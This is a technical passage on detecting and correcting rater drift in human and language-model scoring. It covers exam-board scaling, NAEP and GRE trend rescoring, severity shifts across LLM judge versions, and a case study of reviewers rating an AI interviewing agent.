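Subtracting severity assumes the rater was equally severe on all the responses the correction covers. British exam boards call this correction scaling, and *How effective is fast and automated feedback to examiners* (2009) describes it as a remedy for examiners who fall outside the tolerance but are highly consistent. A board can add or subtract marks over the whole mark range or only part of it.

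The simplest correction shifts each rater's scores so that their average matches the overall average. This requires random assignment of responses to raters. *A Comparison of Rater Calibration Methods* (Denny, 1990) gives the example of a rater who reads only essays from an honours class. If those essays deserve an average of 4 and everyone else's deserve 3, an accurate rater looks about a point too lenient, and the correction takes that point from every honours student. More complicated methods don't always do better. In Denny's simulations, three of nine adjustment methods generally gave worse results than leaving the scores alone. Two simple methods, which matched raters' averages or their averages and spreads, worked well under all the conditions tested.

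A severity estimate can also go out of date. Harik, Clauser and colleagues (2009), in *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework*, studied the clinical skills part of the American medical licensing exam. They found that estimates from one point in time could lose much of their value over several months, and that using them could eventually do more harm than good. To see how, suppose that raters' severities have the same variance, σ², in two periods and a correlation of *r* between them. Subtracting the old severities from the new scores leaves:

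variance of the remaining severity = 2σ² × (1 − *r*)

This is less than σ² only if *r* is above 0.5. Otherwise the programme would do better to leave the scores alone. Subtracting only a fraction *r* of the old severity is safer, because it leaves a variance of σ² × (1 − *r*²), which is never more than σ². If *r* is 0.47, subtracting the old severity in full raises the variance by 6%, while subtracting 47% of it lowers the variance by 22%.

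Zupanc and Štrumbelj analysed essays from the Slovenian school-leaving exam from 2010 to 2014. The correlation between raters' estimated severities in any two years ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, close to the break-even point. Their model had already pulled uncertain estimates towards the average, so subtracting its estimates in full would probably work somewhat better than the formula suggests. They conclude that severity persists over the years, but last year's estimate still looks like a poor substitute for a current one.

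Weighting by reliability requires several ratings per response, and it assumes that each rater's errors are independent and average zero. Each rater's best weight is then inversely proportional to the variance of their errors. If two raters have errors with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.0, the first gets 80% of the weight, and the weighted score has a standard deviation of 0.45, compared with 0.56 for a simple average. But if the first rater becomes one point too severe, the weighted score is 0.8 points too low, compared with 0.5 for the simple average.

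Measuring reliability by agreement with colleagues is riskier still. When two of three raters drift together, the one who kept to the standard looks least reliable and gets the least weight. But weighting can at least limit the damage when a rater becomes less able to tell strong responses from weak ones, which subtracting a constant can't fix. This was the more harmful kind of drift in Park's simulations.

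Discarding a rater's scores assumes that the remaining scores cover the same kinds of response. Suppose one rater handles all 1,000 medical questions in a set of 10,000 chatbot responses. If 20% of the medical responses are harmful and 4% of the others are, the true overall share is 5.6%. Discarding the medical rater's labels lowers the estimate to 4%, and the company loses most of what it knew about medical harm. Discarding also treats the rater's differences from others as errors, which is disputable for safety labels. Even when the differences clearly are errors, removing the worst raters may achieve little. Zupanc and Štrumbelj expect only a small gain from excluding the most biased and unreliable ones.

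### When a rater drifts in the middle of the month

Suppose a rater scores the same number of chatbot answers each day for 20 working days, on a scale from 1 to 5. The correct average score is 3.0 throughout. The rater is 0.2 points too severe for the first ten days, then misreads a reminder about the rubric and is 0.8 points too severe for the last ten. At the end of the month, the company compares the rater's scores on planted responses with the expert scores, finds an average severity of 0.5 and adds 0.5 to every score.

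| Average score | Days 1–10 | Days 11–20 | Whole month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Given by the rater | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| After adding 0.5 to everything | 3.3 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| After adding 0.2, then 0.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The constant correction makes the monthly average exactly right. But the early scores, which were 0.2 too low, are now 0.3 too high, and the late scores are still too low, by 0.3. If the company released a new version of its chatbot on day 11, the new version appears 0.6 points worse than the old one both before and after the correction, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change the difference between them.

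Correcting each day separately would add a lot of noise. With ten planted responses a day and errors that have a standard deviation of 0.8, a daily estimate has a standard error of 0.25. An estimate for each half of the month uses 100 planted responses and has a standard error of 0.08, which is precise enough here. But the company has to find out when the change happened. A plot of the errors over time would help, as would a record of when the rater received the reminder.

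Successful feedback can cause the same problem. If a supervisor talks to a severe rater on day 10 and the rater improves, a correction based on the whole month will again be wrong both before and after the conversation. *How effective is fast and automated feedback to examiners* warns that examiners who receive feedback may change their marking partway through, which makes scaling "untenable". A programme that wants to use both feedback and scaling can treat the rater as a new rater after each conversation, as in the Rasch analysis described earlier.

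### Rescoring or adjustment?

Many testing programmes retrain raters and rescore their work instead of quietly adjusting the results. *Marking consistency metrics* (2016), a study of exam boards in England, lists guidance, retraining and stopping the examiner as the possible responses to an unacceptable mark on a planted answer. According to the education magazine Tes, an examiner who fails too many of these checks may have to permanently stop marking a question, and the board then has their earlier work on it re-marked.

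Part of the reason is experience with statistical correction. *Two methods for the practical analysis of rating data* (2003), from the Dutch testing organisation Cito, judges that modelling raters to correct their bias has not been very successful in practice. Rescoring also produces a judgement of the particular essay, which the programme can defend to a student who appeals. Statistical adjustment changes a student's score because of how the rater scored other students, even if the rater got that student's score right. Zupanc and Štrumbelj think legal obstacles make Slovenia unlikely to adjust grades for rater bias. Denny adds that adjustment may be politically unacceptable in some places, and that people whose scores go down are likely to object most. Retraining also deals with the cause, if it works.

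Denny nevertheless makes a good case for adjustment with an invented example. Two students write borderline essays and need a total of seven points from two raters to graduate. One student gets two strict raters, who each give a 3, and fails. The other gets two lenient raters, who each give a 4, and passes. The strict raters' averages are a point below the overall average, and the lenient raters' are a point above it. Adjusting the scores would reverse both results. This would be hard to explain to the second student, but leaving the scores alone would fail the first because of who read the essay.

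Adjustment also takes little work. In the Slovenian exam, where two raters score each essay, the typical error is about 2 points on a 50-point scale. Zupanc and Štrumbelj estimate that removing differences in severity would reduce it to 1.5 points, while adding a third rater would reduce it to 1.67 and would have required 38,910 more readings to cover every essay in their data. Their estimate assumes that the programme knows each rater's severity exactly, so the real benefit of adjustment would be smaller. Most of the error comes from inconsistency, which adjustment does not correct.

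Programmes can combine the two approaches. WJEC's *Marking of examination scripts* describes quality checks at a Welsh exam board, which include both adjusting an examiner's marks and having a senior examiner re-mark the scripts. A programme can also publish its adjustment rule before scoring begins and keep the original score next to the adjusted one, so that anyone can check or undo the change.

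Denny considers adjustment unnecessary when a school district only wants to know whether writing is improving, since individual scores don't matter. But drift that all the raters share would still distort the trend. In *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking*, Yen, Ochieng and colleagues used rescored first-year papers from a US statewide test to adjust the second year's results for rater severity.

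## Scoring old responses again: ETS trend studies and language-model judges

Programmes use trend rescoring to check whether a whole panel's scoring has drifted. Today's raters score old responses again without knowing which responses are old. Unlike validity responses, these don't need scores from an expert panel, because the earlier raters' scores are the standard.

The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) relies on this method for the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tracks American students' knowledge over decades. NCES's *NAEP Item Scoring Process* requires raters to score old responses consistently before they start on the current year's, and throughout the season. Agreement between old and new scores should be close to the agreement between two raters in the earlier year. NCES allows a difference of 8% on items with two or three score levels and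 10% on items with four to six. The average score on the old responses should also stay the same.

An older NAEP procedure, described in NCES's *t statistics*, tested the average with a paired t-test:

*t* = average of (new score − old score) ÷ standard error of that average

If *t* fell outside the range from −1.5 to 1.5, raters stopped scoring the item until their trainer and supervisor had decided what to do, which was usually to discuss more responses with the raters or retrain them. The limit is strict, since about 13% of items with no change in scoring would fall outside it by chance, but a needless discussion does much less harm than a season of wrong scores.

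Retraining may not restore the old standard. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, mention two further options. A programme can treat the item as a different item in each year or, in extreme cases, drop it. According to NCES's *Treatment of Items in NAEP Assessments*, NAEP may analyse an item separately by year if its responses differ between years, and it rarely deletes one. Students still get credit for their answers to a separated item, but the item no longer helps compare years. Losing one of ten shared items this way is acceptable, but if raters have drifted on all ten, separating them leaves no items to link the years, and the programme has to rescore or adjust.

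Trend studies can give reassuring results. *Evaluating and Maintaining the Psychometric and Scoring Characteristics of the Revised Analytical Writing Measure* (Robin and Kim, 2014) describes one on the GRE. ETS randomly chose 1,308 students' essays from autumn 2011, and the same pool of raters rescored them in March and again in August 2012. The averages were 3.53 and 3.56 on a scale from 0 to 6, a difference of about 3% of a standard deviation. The study compared the two rescorings with each other, so it can't show whether scoring had already drifted between autumn and March.

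### When the choice of old responses creates the drift

A random sample like the one in the GRE study can contain too few responses with rare scores to show whether raters still recognise them. If only 2% of students earned the top score, a sample of 200 contains about four such responses. Programmes therefore often choose equal numbers of responses at each old score, or combine this with random sampling. NAEP combines the two, partly to get enough responses with rare scores to diagnose problems.

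Donoghue and Sgammato use a small example to show how this affects a paired test. Each of their three samples contains 100 old responses, originally scored 1 or 2. In all three samples, today's raters give a 1 to half of the responses that originally got a 1 and a 2 to the other half. They split the responses that originally got a 2 in the same way.

| Old scores in the sample | Old average | New average | Change | *t* | Apparent result |
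|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ones, 50 twos | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | No drift |
| 10 ones, 90 twos | 1.9 | 1.5 | −0.4 | −6.8 | Raters became stricter |
| 80 ones, 20 twos | 1.2 | 1.5 | +0.3 | 4.7 | Raters became more lenient |

(The published version labels the old scores as new and the new as old, but the scoring is identical across the samples only when read this way round.)

The cause is regression to the mean, this time in responses instead of raters. Many of the high old scores were partly luck, so those responses tend to get lower scores when someone else reads them. The example is extreme because the new scores are unrelated to the old ones, but any disagreement between raters causes some of this effect. It disappears only if the sample has the same mix of scores as the original work.

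*Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) shows that the mix of scores in a sample also distorts agreement rates. If raters agree on 95% of answers that deserve a zero and on 70% of the rest, a sample with 20% zeros gives 75% agreement, and one with 50% zeros gives 82.5%. Weighting the results back to the original mix corrects the expected value, but the usual significance tests may still be wrong.

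Donoghue and Sgammato's remedy uses second scores from the original year, which many programmes already have because they double-score part of the work. According to NCES, NAEP collects about 1,000 second scores per item in its large assessments and about 500 in smaller ones. The analyst takes only responses with the same first score, say a 2, and compares the second scores such responses received at the time with the scores they receive today. Neither of these scores determined which responses were chosen, so if the standard hasn't changed, regression to the mean affects both equally and the two averages should match.

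The analyst repeats this at each original score *k* and combines the results:

*E* = sum of *w*ₖ × (new average − original second average) ÷ √(sum of *w*ₖ² × SEₖ²)

The weight *w*ₖ reflects how common score *k* was in the original work, and SEₖ is the standard error of the difference at that score. An *E* above about 2 or below about −2 suggests drift. If the original second raters in the example also split every group evenly, *E* is zero for all three samples.

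To test the method, Donoghue and Sgammato simulated 78,750 combinations of conditions, with 1,000 data sets for each combination and 50 to 1,000 rescored responses in each data set. When scoring had not changed, the paired test gave far too many false alarms for samples with equal numbers at each score, and generally too many for mixed samples. The six versions of the score-by-score test had average false-alarm rates between 1.2% and 2.2%, below the usual 5%, whatever the mix of scores. The weighted version shown above detected real changes most often, 79% of the time on average. Versions that used only the order of the scores, not the size of the gaps between them, did almost as well.

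In more than half of the conditions with a real change, the detection rate was practically 100%, but many of those changes were large. On the logit scale from the AP example, the smallest simulated shift in severity is about 0.6 logits for items that separate strong and weak responses poorly, and 1.7 logits for those that separate them best. The tests also detected little when only discrimination changed.

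### Rechecking only the harmful labels

A company that rechecks old safety labels may choose only the responses that raters labelled harmful, since they are few and matter most. Take the 10,000 chatbot responses from January, of which raters labelled 8% harmful. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 really are harmful. The raters correctly label 420 of these as harmful (84%) and wrongly label 380 of the 9,500 harmless ones as harmful (4%).

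In March, raters with the same standard recheck the 800 flagged responses. They flag 84% of the 420 and 4% of the 380, or 368 in all. Because more than half the harmful labels are gone, the company concludes that its raters have become much more lenient. But the same raters would also have flagged 432 of the 9,200 responses that nobody rechecked, which would have brought the total back to 800.

| Raters in March | Flags among January's 800 flagged | Flags among the other 9,200 | Total |
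|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (flag 84% of harmful, 4% of harmless) | 368 | 432 | 800 |
| More lenient (60% and 2%) | 260 | 230 | 490 |
| Quicker to flag harmless responses (84% and 8%) | 383 | 797 | 1,180 |

These figures apply only if raters make mistakes independently, but raters tend to misjudge the same borderline responses. More of the January flags would therefore remain, though the error would still be in the same direction.

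If second raters had independently labelled some of the same responses in January, the company would know that they confirmed only about 46% of flags at that time. A 46% confirmation rate in March would then mean no change, while the 32% in the lenient case would indicate drift. Detecting that drift requires enough double labels. If the company had double-labelled 10% of the January work, only about 80 flagged responses would have a second label, and the fall from 46% to 32% would be just over two standard errors.

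Even when done correctly, a comparison of flagged responses alone can miss a large change in how raters flag. When raters become more likely to flag harmless responses, the total number of flags rises by nearly half, but the share of old flags they confirm rises only from 46% to 48%. The company therefore has to recheck some of the unflagged responses too.

### A scoring engine as the reference

Trend rescoring takes up raters' time, whereas a program that scores every live response by fixed rules could provide a standing reference at little extra cost. In the GRE procedure that Robin and Kim describe, a trained rater and ETS's e-rater engine each score every essay. If the two scores are close, the human score counts. If not, a second person scores the essay, and the final score is the average of the two human scores.

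Suppose human raters and an automated scoring engine both average 3.6 in spring, but in autumn the raters average 3.4 while the engine still averages 3.6. If the autumn essays are the same kind of work, the raters have probably become stricter. Trapani, Bridgeman and Breyer (2014), in *Using Automated Scoring as a Trend Score*, examined this use of e-rater on the GRE and concluded that tracking the gap between human and engine scores helps keep the meaning of scores consistent over time. Wang and von Davier (2014), in *Monitoring of Scoring Using the e-rater Automated Scoring System and Human Raters*, propose ways to monitor raters and the engine together, so that a programme can detect and correct changes in severity. *Monitoring the performance of human and automated scores for spoken responses* (2018) uses control charts and other statistics to monitor human raters and SpeechRater, an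 engine that scores speech.

Monitoring the engine also makes sense, because the gap between its scores and the raters' can change even when the raters haven't. ETS varies the instructions for its essay tasks to discourage students from memorising text. If polished memorised paragraphs raise the engine's scores but not the raters', the gap will grow as more students use them, and the raters will appear to have become stricter.

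Engines also learn from human scores. Shin, Wolfe and Wilson, in *Human rater monitoring with automated scoring engines*, warn that engine scores may not be stable enough to estimate several rater effects at once, because engines are built to predict the scores in particular data sets. Retraining an engine on recent scores is riskier still. If raters have become 0.2 points stricter, an engine retrained on their new scores becomes stricter too, which closes the gap between human and engine scores that revealed the drift.

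### Twelve language models score the same essays

Language models can score responses from a written rubric without training for each task, which makes them a tempting reference. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) audited 12 models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen in August 2026, having fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. The models scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam and 1,400 English essays, three times each, though one model became unavailable before the English part. The study took 110,571 model calls and cost about $460.

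On the Brazilian scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe 189 points below, a spread of 219 points. Their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so a model's correlation does not indicate its severity. On the English essays, two trained human raters differed by at most 1% of the score range on average, compared with a spread of 15% to 33% among the models. A range across 11 models will be wider than a gap between two people, but the standard deviation of the models' severities was still 8 to 15 times what the human pairs imply.

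The human scores for the Brazilian essays are a weak benchmark. They came from online correction platforms, with one set of scores per essay and no information about the raters. This makes it uncertain how far each model was from a correct standard, but doesn't affect the differences between models.

As with human raters, a changing offset is a bigger problem than a large but constant one. The offset changed with every new version that Sunkavalli tested:

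| Old version → new version | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Claude Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much stricter with the next, so the effect of one update doesn't predict the effect of another. If a programme replaced Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6 halfway through a year, its human raters would suddenly appear 133 points more lenient relative to the model, even if they hadn't changed. These models already have successors, whose offsets need to be measured separately.

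Agreement with human scores clearly changed in four of the five cases, and the Llama result was inconclusive. This refuted the audit's hypothesis that version changes cause "silent drift", in which severity changes but agreement doesn't. A company that tracked only agreement would have a fair chance of noticing an update, but it probably couldn't tell whether the model had become stricter or more lenient.

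Two other predictions failed. Sunkavalli expected that correcting for severity would change which models ranked highest on agreement, but the largest reversal was a difference of 0.029 in agreement, short of the 0.107 needed to rule out chance. The test was too conservative to exclude smaller reversals. The models also failed to match the accuracy of a second trained rater on three of the four English tasks. Averaging repeated scores from one model made them more stable but did not remove its bias.

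Detecting a version change takes few essays. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions and running a paired test had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts. The smallest shift, 19 points, needed about 100 essays. The difference between the two versions' scores had a standard deviation of at least 47 points across essays, so with 20 essays the standard error is at least 10.5 points, and a 19-point shift is less than two standard errors. The paired test is valid here because nobody chose the essays by the old version's scores.

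### What has to stay frozen

A model can serve as a reference for human raters only if it applies the same standard in March as in January. That standard depends on more than the model version.

| What to freeze | Evidence from the audit |
|---|---|
| Model version | Updates moved average scores by 19 to 133 points |
| Structure of the rubric | Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones moved severity by up to 0.79 standard deviations, depending on the model |
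| Wording of the rubric | A paraphrase largely preserved the order of the models' severities in Portuguese (rank correlation 0.89) but much less so in English (0.56) |
| Temperature, which controls the randomness of the output | Severity moved by nine points at most, but a higher temperature made repeated scores less consistent |
| Software and hardware that run the model | The audit could not separate their effect from that of the version |

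The list should also include the rule for converting the model's output into a score. Some models gave scores of 100 on a scale that allowed only multiples of 40, and Sunkavalli rounded such scores by a rule fixed in advance. A programme that subtracts the model's offset should also keep that correction fixed until it has a reason to measure the offset again.

With a hosted model, the customer controls only some of this. A model's name may point to different versions over time, and even a dated version runs on software that the provider can change. The safest option is to run a saved copy of an open-weight model on fixed software. Otherwise, the programme can score a fixed set of essays on a schedule and compare the results with the first scores. Sunkavalli did this with 12 essays at temperature zero, and the checks revealed that the provider had blocked access to Sonnet 4 partway through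 the study. A model that refuses every request is easy to notice, so this episode doesn't show whether 12 essays can detect a subtle change.

Even when everything else is frozen, the responses can change. On the Brazilian essays, the models averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth and 216 below for the strongest. If a tenth of the essays moved from the weakest group to the strongest, the average gap between models and people would shift by about 28 points without any drift, which is more than the Opus update caused. Regression to the mean exaggerates these figures, because the same human scores were used to group the essays and to compare with the models. On the English essays, where a second rater's scores avoided this problem, the pattern held on two tasks, was absent on one and reversed on another. A programme therefore has to compare the gap between models and people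 among responses of similar quality, and check it against some expert-scored responses from the current work.

The provider will eventually withdraw the model. Measuring each version's offset on 100 human-scored essays removed, on average, the false 133-point drop between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, with an error of 13 points or less in 95% of simulated cases. The programme should also store the old model's scores on those essays while that model is still available, since Sunkavalli could not collect any English scores from Sonnet 4 after the provider cut off access.

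## An AI interviewing agent: when a new reviewer hides improvement

Adding one human reviewer changes only part of a panel, but it can distort the average rating as badly as switching to a new model version, which replaces the rater all at once. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) examines such a case at a firm whose AI agent interviews job applicants by voice and video.

The firm's reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, from 29 March to 24 August 2026. Their checklist covered nine aspects of the agent's behaviour, such as latency (how long it pauses), audio quality and the structure of the conversation. Zhang and Esposito average the nine scores into an index, expressed in standard deviations (SD) across recordings. Reviewers also flagged critical failures and gave an overall impression from 1 to 10. Reviewer A scored in every batch. Reviewer B, who was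 stricter, joined in May and did about half the work from then on. Reviewer C scored in only one batch.

The paper doesn't list its authors' affiliations. The web page for an earlier paper of theirs, *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), lists Esposito as chief economist at the AI company micro1 and Zhang at Harvard University. micro1's *Cortex for Enterprises* advertises expert evaluation and continuous monitoring of AI agents. The company therefore stands to gain if other firms decide they need regular human evaluation, though this doesn't show that the interviewing agent is micro1's.

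### What goes into a raw average

The model behind the analysis is simple:

score = state of the agent in that batch + offset of the reviewer + noise

The offset is severity with the sign reversed, measured against reviewer A. B scored 0.79 SD below A on the same batches, so B's offset is −0.79 and A's is zero. Averaging over a batch gives:

raw average = state of the agent + sum over reviewers of (share of the batch × offset) + average noise

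Now subtract an earlier batch from a later one. If each reviewer's offset stays the same, then:

change in raw average = change in the agent + sum over reviewers of (change in share × offset) + change in noise

B had not yet started on 9 May, but scored 112 of the 260 interviews (43%) on 10 August. This change in the panel lowered the average by 0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34 SD, so the raw average rose by only 0.13 SD while the adjusted estimate for the agent rose by 0.48 SD (the figures are off by 0.01 because of rounding). The adjusted estimate still contains the noise, so Zhang and Esposito also smooth it across batches. The smoothed index rises by 0.53 SD from 29 March to 10 August, with a standard error of 0.07.

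Most of the distortion came in one step, when A and B divided up 204 interviews on 21 May. B scored 95 of them, which would have lowered the average by 0.37 even if the agent had not changed. Later changes in workload also affected the average. B's share of the scoring fell from 54% in the two batches before the firm released a new version on 29 July to 42% in the two batches after it, which alone would raise the raw average by nearly 0.10. The adjusted index rose by 0.12 around the release, so the raw figures would make the improvement look almost twice as large as it was.

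| Measure | B compared with A on the same batches | Raw trend per month | Adjusted trend per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | −0.79 SD | +0.002 SD | +0.102 SD |
| Critical failures | −2.2 percentage points | −1.16 points | −0.78 points |
| Overall impression | +0.09 SD | +0.059 SD | +0.034 SD |

The raw index showed no improvement after five months of engineering. The adjusted trend has a standard error of 0.021, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The new reviewer had the opposite effect on critical failures. B flagged fewer of them than A, which made the raw improvement look larger than the adjusted one. The adjusted improvement in critical failures could easily be due to chance. A company can't assume that a strict new reviewer will make every measure look worse.

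One reviewer could distort the results this much because the agent changed little compared with how much individual interviews vary. An interview's batch explains only 1.4% of the variation in the index, while batch and reviewer together explain 16.2%.

### One correction per reviewer is not enough

B was not equally strict about everything, so adding 0.79 to all of B's scores would correct some too much and others too little. B scored 1.40 SD below A on latency but only 0.13 SD below on conversation structure. The two agreed closely on whether the video froze or the sound and picture were out of sync, but disagreed on latency, pacing and audio quality, which require judgements of degree, such as how long a pause is too long.

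Suppose the firm adds 0.79 SD to B's score on every aspect in the 10 August batch. Because B scored only part of the batch, this raises each aspect's average by 0.34 SD. B's scores had lowered the latency average by 0.60 SD, so it is still 0.26 SD too low. They had lowered the conversation structure average by only 0.06 SD, so it is now 0.28 SD too high. The engineers might then look for a latency problem that began when B was hired. Zhang and Esposito therefore estimate a separate offset for each aspect. For latency, it may be better still to have software time the pauses.

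The gap also varied from batch to batch. On the index, B was 0.53 below A on 1 June, the smallest gap, and 0.90 below on 29 June, the largest. A statistical test rejects a constant gap (*p* = 0.015). Adding a constant 0.79 to B's scores corrects the first batch too much and the second too little. Because B scored about half of each batch, this creates a false fall of about 0.19 SD in the agent's score within a month, compared with A's own scores. Each of the two gaps has a standard error of 0.09, so some of the difference is probably noise. Errors like this matter little for a five-month trend because they go in both directions, but they are too large for judging whether last week's release helped.

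A fixed correction works even less well for critical failures. B's rate was 7.2 percentage points below A's on 21 May, but from mid-July the two were never more than 0.6 points apart. B may have changed, but the failures had also become rarer, which left less room for the rates to differ. If A flags 2% of interviews, B's rate can't be 2.2 points lower. A model of the log-odds, such as the Rasch model, avoids such impossible corrections.

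Language-model judges have the same problem when a company updates them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals. One new version of Qwen was about 0.3 SD more lenient than the old one, which a company could mostly fix by adjusting the scores. The new version of Mistral Small was also more lenient on average, but it gave 93% of the proposals an identical score, so no adjustment could recover the differences between them. Across the study, a single conversion from old scores to new could correct the average but removed less than 8% of the disagreement over individual proposals. Zhang and Yang suggest testing a new judge with about 200 calls on known proposals before using it, to find out whether its scores need adjusting, the work needs rescoring, or the judge is unusable.

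### The reviewer who scored every batch

Reviewer A's scores provide a check that needs no correction. A was on the panel throughout, so a trend in A's scores alone can't come from a change in the panel and doesn't depend on B's offset being constant. That trend is 0.124 SD per month, slightly steeper than the adjusted 0.102.

Individual comparisons can differ more. On 10 August, B was 0.68 below A, a smaller gap than usual. Calculated from the raw averages, A's own scores rose by about 0.42 between 9 May and that date, compared with the adjusted figure of 0.48. Both are well above the raw figure of 0.13.

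This check works only if A's standard stayed constant. If A had become 0.12 SD more lenient each month while the agent did not improve, the result would look the same. B provides some protection, because the gap between A and B would have widened if only A had grown more lenient. A straight line through the nine gaps in the paper has a slope of almost zero, with a standard error of about 0.05 SD a month after allowing for the extra scatter. This is evidence against one reviewer drifting alone at 0.1 SD a month, but drift at half that rate could easily go undetected.

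B's scores offer no such protection before 21 May. The largest step in the adjusted index, 0.34 SD, comes between 21 May and 1 June, just after B joined, which makes it harder to interpret. Zhang and Esposito suggest a delayed effect of an April release, a change the engineers did not log, or a different mix of interviews. A may also have begun to score differently after B joined, for example because the two discussed the checklist.

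### Overlap as the remedy

None of these estimates would have been possible if B had simply replaced A. The average would have fallen by 0.79 SD for reasons unrelated to the agent, and nobody could have distinguished the new reviewer's severity from a decline in the agent's performance. Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of every batch to two reviewers, keeping at least one reviewer on every batch, and estimating the reviewers' offsets within batches before reporting any trend. This is the kind of connected design AP researchers needed, with batches linking the reviewers.

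Linking reviewers through shared batches is less reliable than linking them through shared interviews. If the firm had sent B the more difficult interviews in each batch, B would have looked too strict. Having both reviewers score the same interviews rules this out and needs fewer readings. With 130 different interviews each and a typical spread of 0.89 SD, the gap between the reviewers in one batch has a standard error of 0.11. If their scores for the same interview correlated at 0.7, about 40 interviews scored by both would give the same precision. This would add 40 readings to a batch of 260, or about 15% more work.

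### How long does an evaluation stay informative?

Even a perfectly adjusted score describes the agent only at the time of the interviews. Zhang and Esposito treat the agent's state as a random walk, in which the variance of the movement grows by an amount *q* each week. They choose the *q* that best fits the changes between batches after allowing for sampling noise. If the firm stops evaluating, its uncertainty after *h* weeks is:

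variance = *P* + *q* × *h*

*P* is the uncertainty left after the last batch. An evaluation stops being informative, on this definition, when the uncertainty is as large as a change the firm would want to know about. If *D* is the size of that change, then:

useful life in weeks = (*D*² − *P*) ÷ *q*

To estimate *q*, Zhang and Esposito exclude periods when the firm released a new version, because the firm can plan an evaluation after each release. The remaining movement has a standard deviation of 0.086 a week, so *q* is about 0.0074. For *D*, they use 0.20, the largest change in the index around any release. Their forecasts imply a *P* of about 0.003, which gives (0.04 − 0.003) ÷ 0.0074, or five weeks. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) also suggests a timescale of weeks for AI agents in changing markets, compared with years for a stable classifier.

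The five-week interval is too uncertain to write into a contract, though. With only 14 batches, the estimated useful life ranges from 1 to 21 weeks. The agent also didn't move like a random walk. Once the model allows a jump in late May, its best estimate of the remaining weekly movement is zero. The five-week figure therefore depends largely on one unexplained jump, which may not have been a change in the agent.

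How often to evaluate also depends on money. Let *c* be the cost of a batch and *κ* the weekly loss per unit of variance in the firm's estimate. If the firm evaluates every *h* weeks, its average uncertainty between batches is *P* + *qh*/2, so:

average cost per week = *c* ÷ *h* + *κ* × (*P* + *qh*/2)

Frequent evaluation raises the first term and lowers the second. When each batch is large enough that *P* hardly depends on *h*, the total is lowest at:

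best interval = √(2*c* ÷ (*κ* × *q*))

Zhang and Esposito did not calculate an interval because they had no figures for *c* or *κ*. In an invented example, a batch costs $3,000 and being wrong about the agent by 0.1 SD costs $2,000 a week. The variance is 0.01, so *κ* is $200,000 and the best interval is two weeks. Over the paper's whole range for *q*, the best interval runs from about one week to just over four. This range is much narrower than the one for the useful life because the formula takes the square root of *q*.

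The formula assumes that the firm acts on what it learns. This firm got results about every two weeks but changed the live agent only three times in five months. Evaluating more often would have helped little unless the firm could also fix problems faster.

### What two reviewers cannot settle

The study had only two regular reviewers, so we can infer little about how strict the next one will be. In a single batch, C's scores were 0.31 SD below A's on the index and 0.88 below on overall impression, where B's were slightly above A's. The study also had no expert scores, so we don't know whether A or B was closer to the right standard. The adjusted index shows how the agent changed on A's scale, which may be too lenient.

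The mix of jobs and applicants also changed. Software jobs grew from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May, and the share of applicants who were referred fell from 79% for April's job postings to 44% for August's. The recordings contain no information about the job or the applicant, so the analysis can't adjust for either change. But these shifts are probably too small to explain the whole improvement. For the growth in software jobs to raise the index by 0.53 SD, software interviews would have to score 5.3 SD higher than others. For the fall in referrals to explain the rise of 0.48 since May, interviews with non-referred applicants would have to score about 1.4 SD higher than those with referred applicants, while individual interviews typically vary by 0.89. A more believable difference of 0.3 SD would account for about 0.1 of the rise.

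The pattern of improvement also suggests that the agent itself got better. The share of interviews with a fault in conversation structure fell from 63% to 23%, and the engineers had been working on that part of the system. Conversation structure is the only one of the nine aspects whose improvement remains statistically significant after the paper's strictest correction for multiple testing.

However, a better checklist score doesn't necessarily mean a better interview. Overall impressions of the live agent show no clear trend. On a test version that applicants never used, the average impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 while the checklist scores barely moved. The checklist didn't cover whatever bothered the reviewer, so it is worth continuing to ask for an overall judgement.

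Comparing B with A cannot detect drift that the two share, and neither can following A alone. Support tickets provide some evidence from outside the panel. From May to September, the ratio of interview-related tickets to technical tickets fell by about 10% a month, and the number of interview-related tickets per interview fell by about 7% a month. The total number of interview-related tickets did not fall, though, and applicants who find jobs through different channels may differ in how readily they complain.

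Because the firm has the recordings, it could also test for shared drift directly through trend rescoring. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) applies the same principle to language-model judges, which regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled items. When Li switched the judge to a new version without changing the system under evaluation, the method correctly attributed the drift to the judge in all 60 runs.

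## Preference labels: what drifts when raters only choose between two responses

Reviewer B's strictness hid months of improvement in the interviewing agent because B scored each interview separately. If the firm had shown its reviewers two interviews side by side and asked which was better, B's strictness would have applied equally to both and not affected the choice. Companies that train chatbots collect most of their preference labels this way, which removes one of the main problems the testing programmes face but leaves several others.

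The Bradley–Terry model, the usual basis for reward models, shows why severity drops out:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

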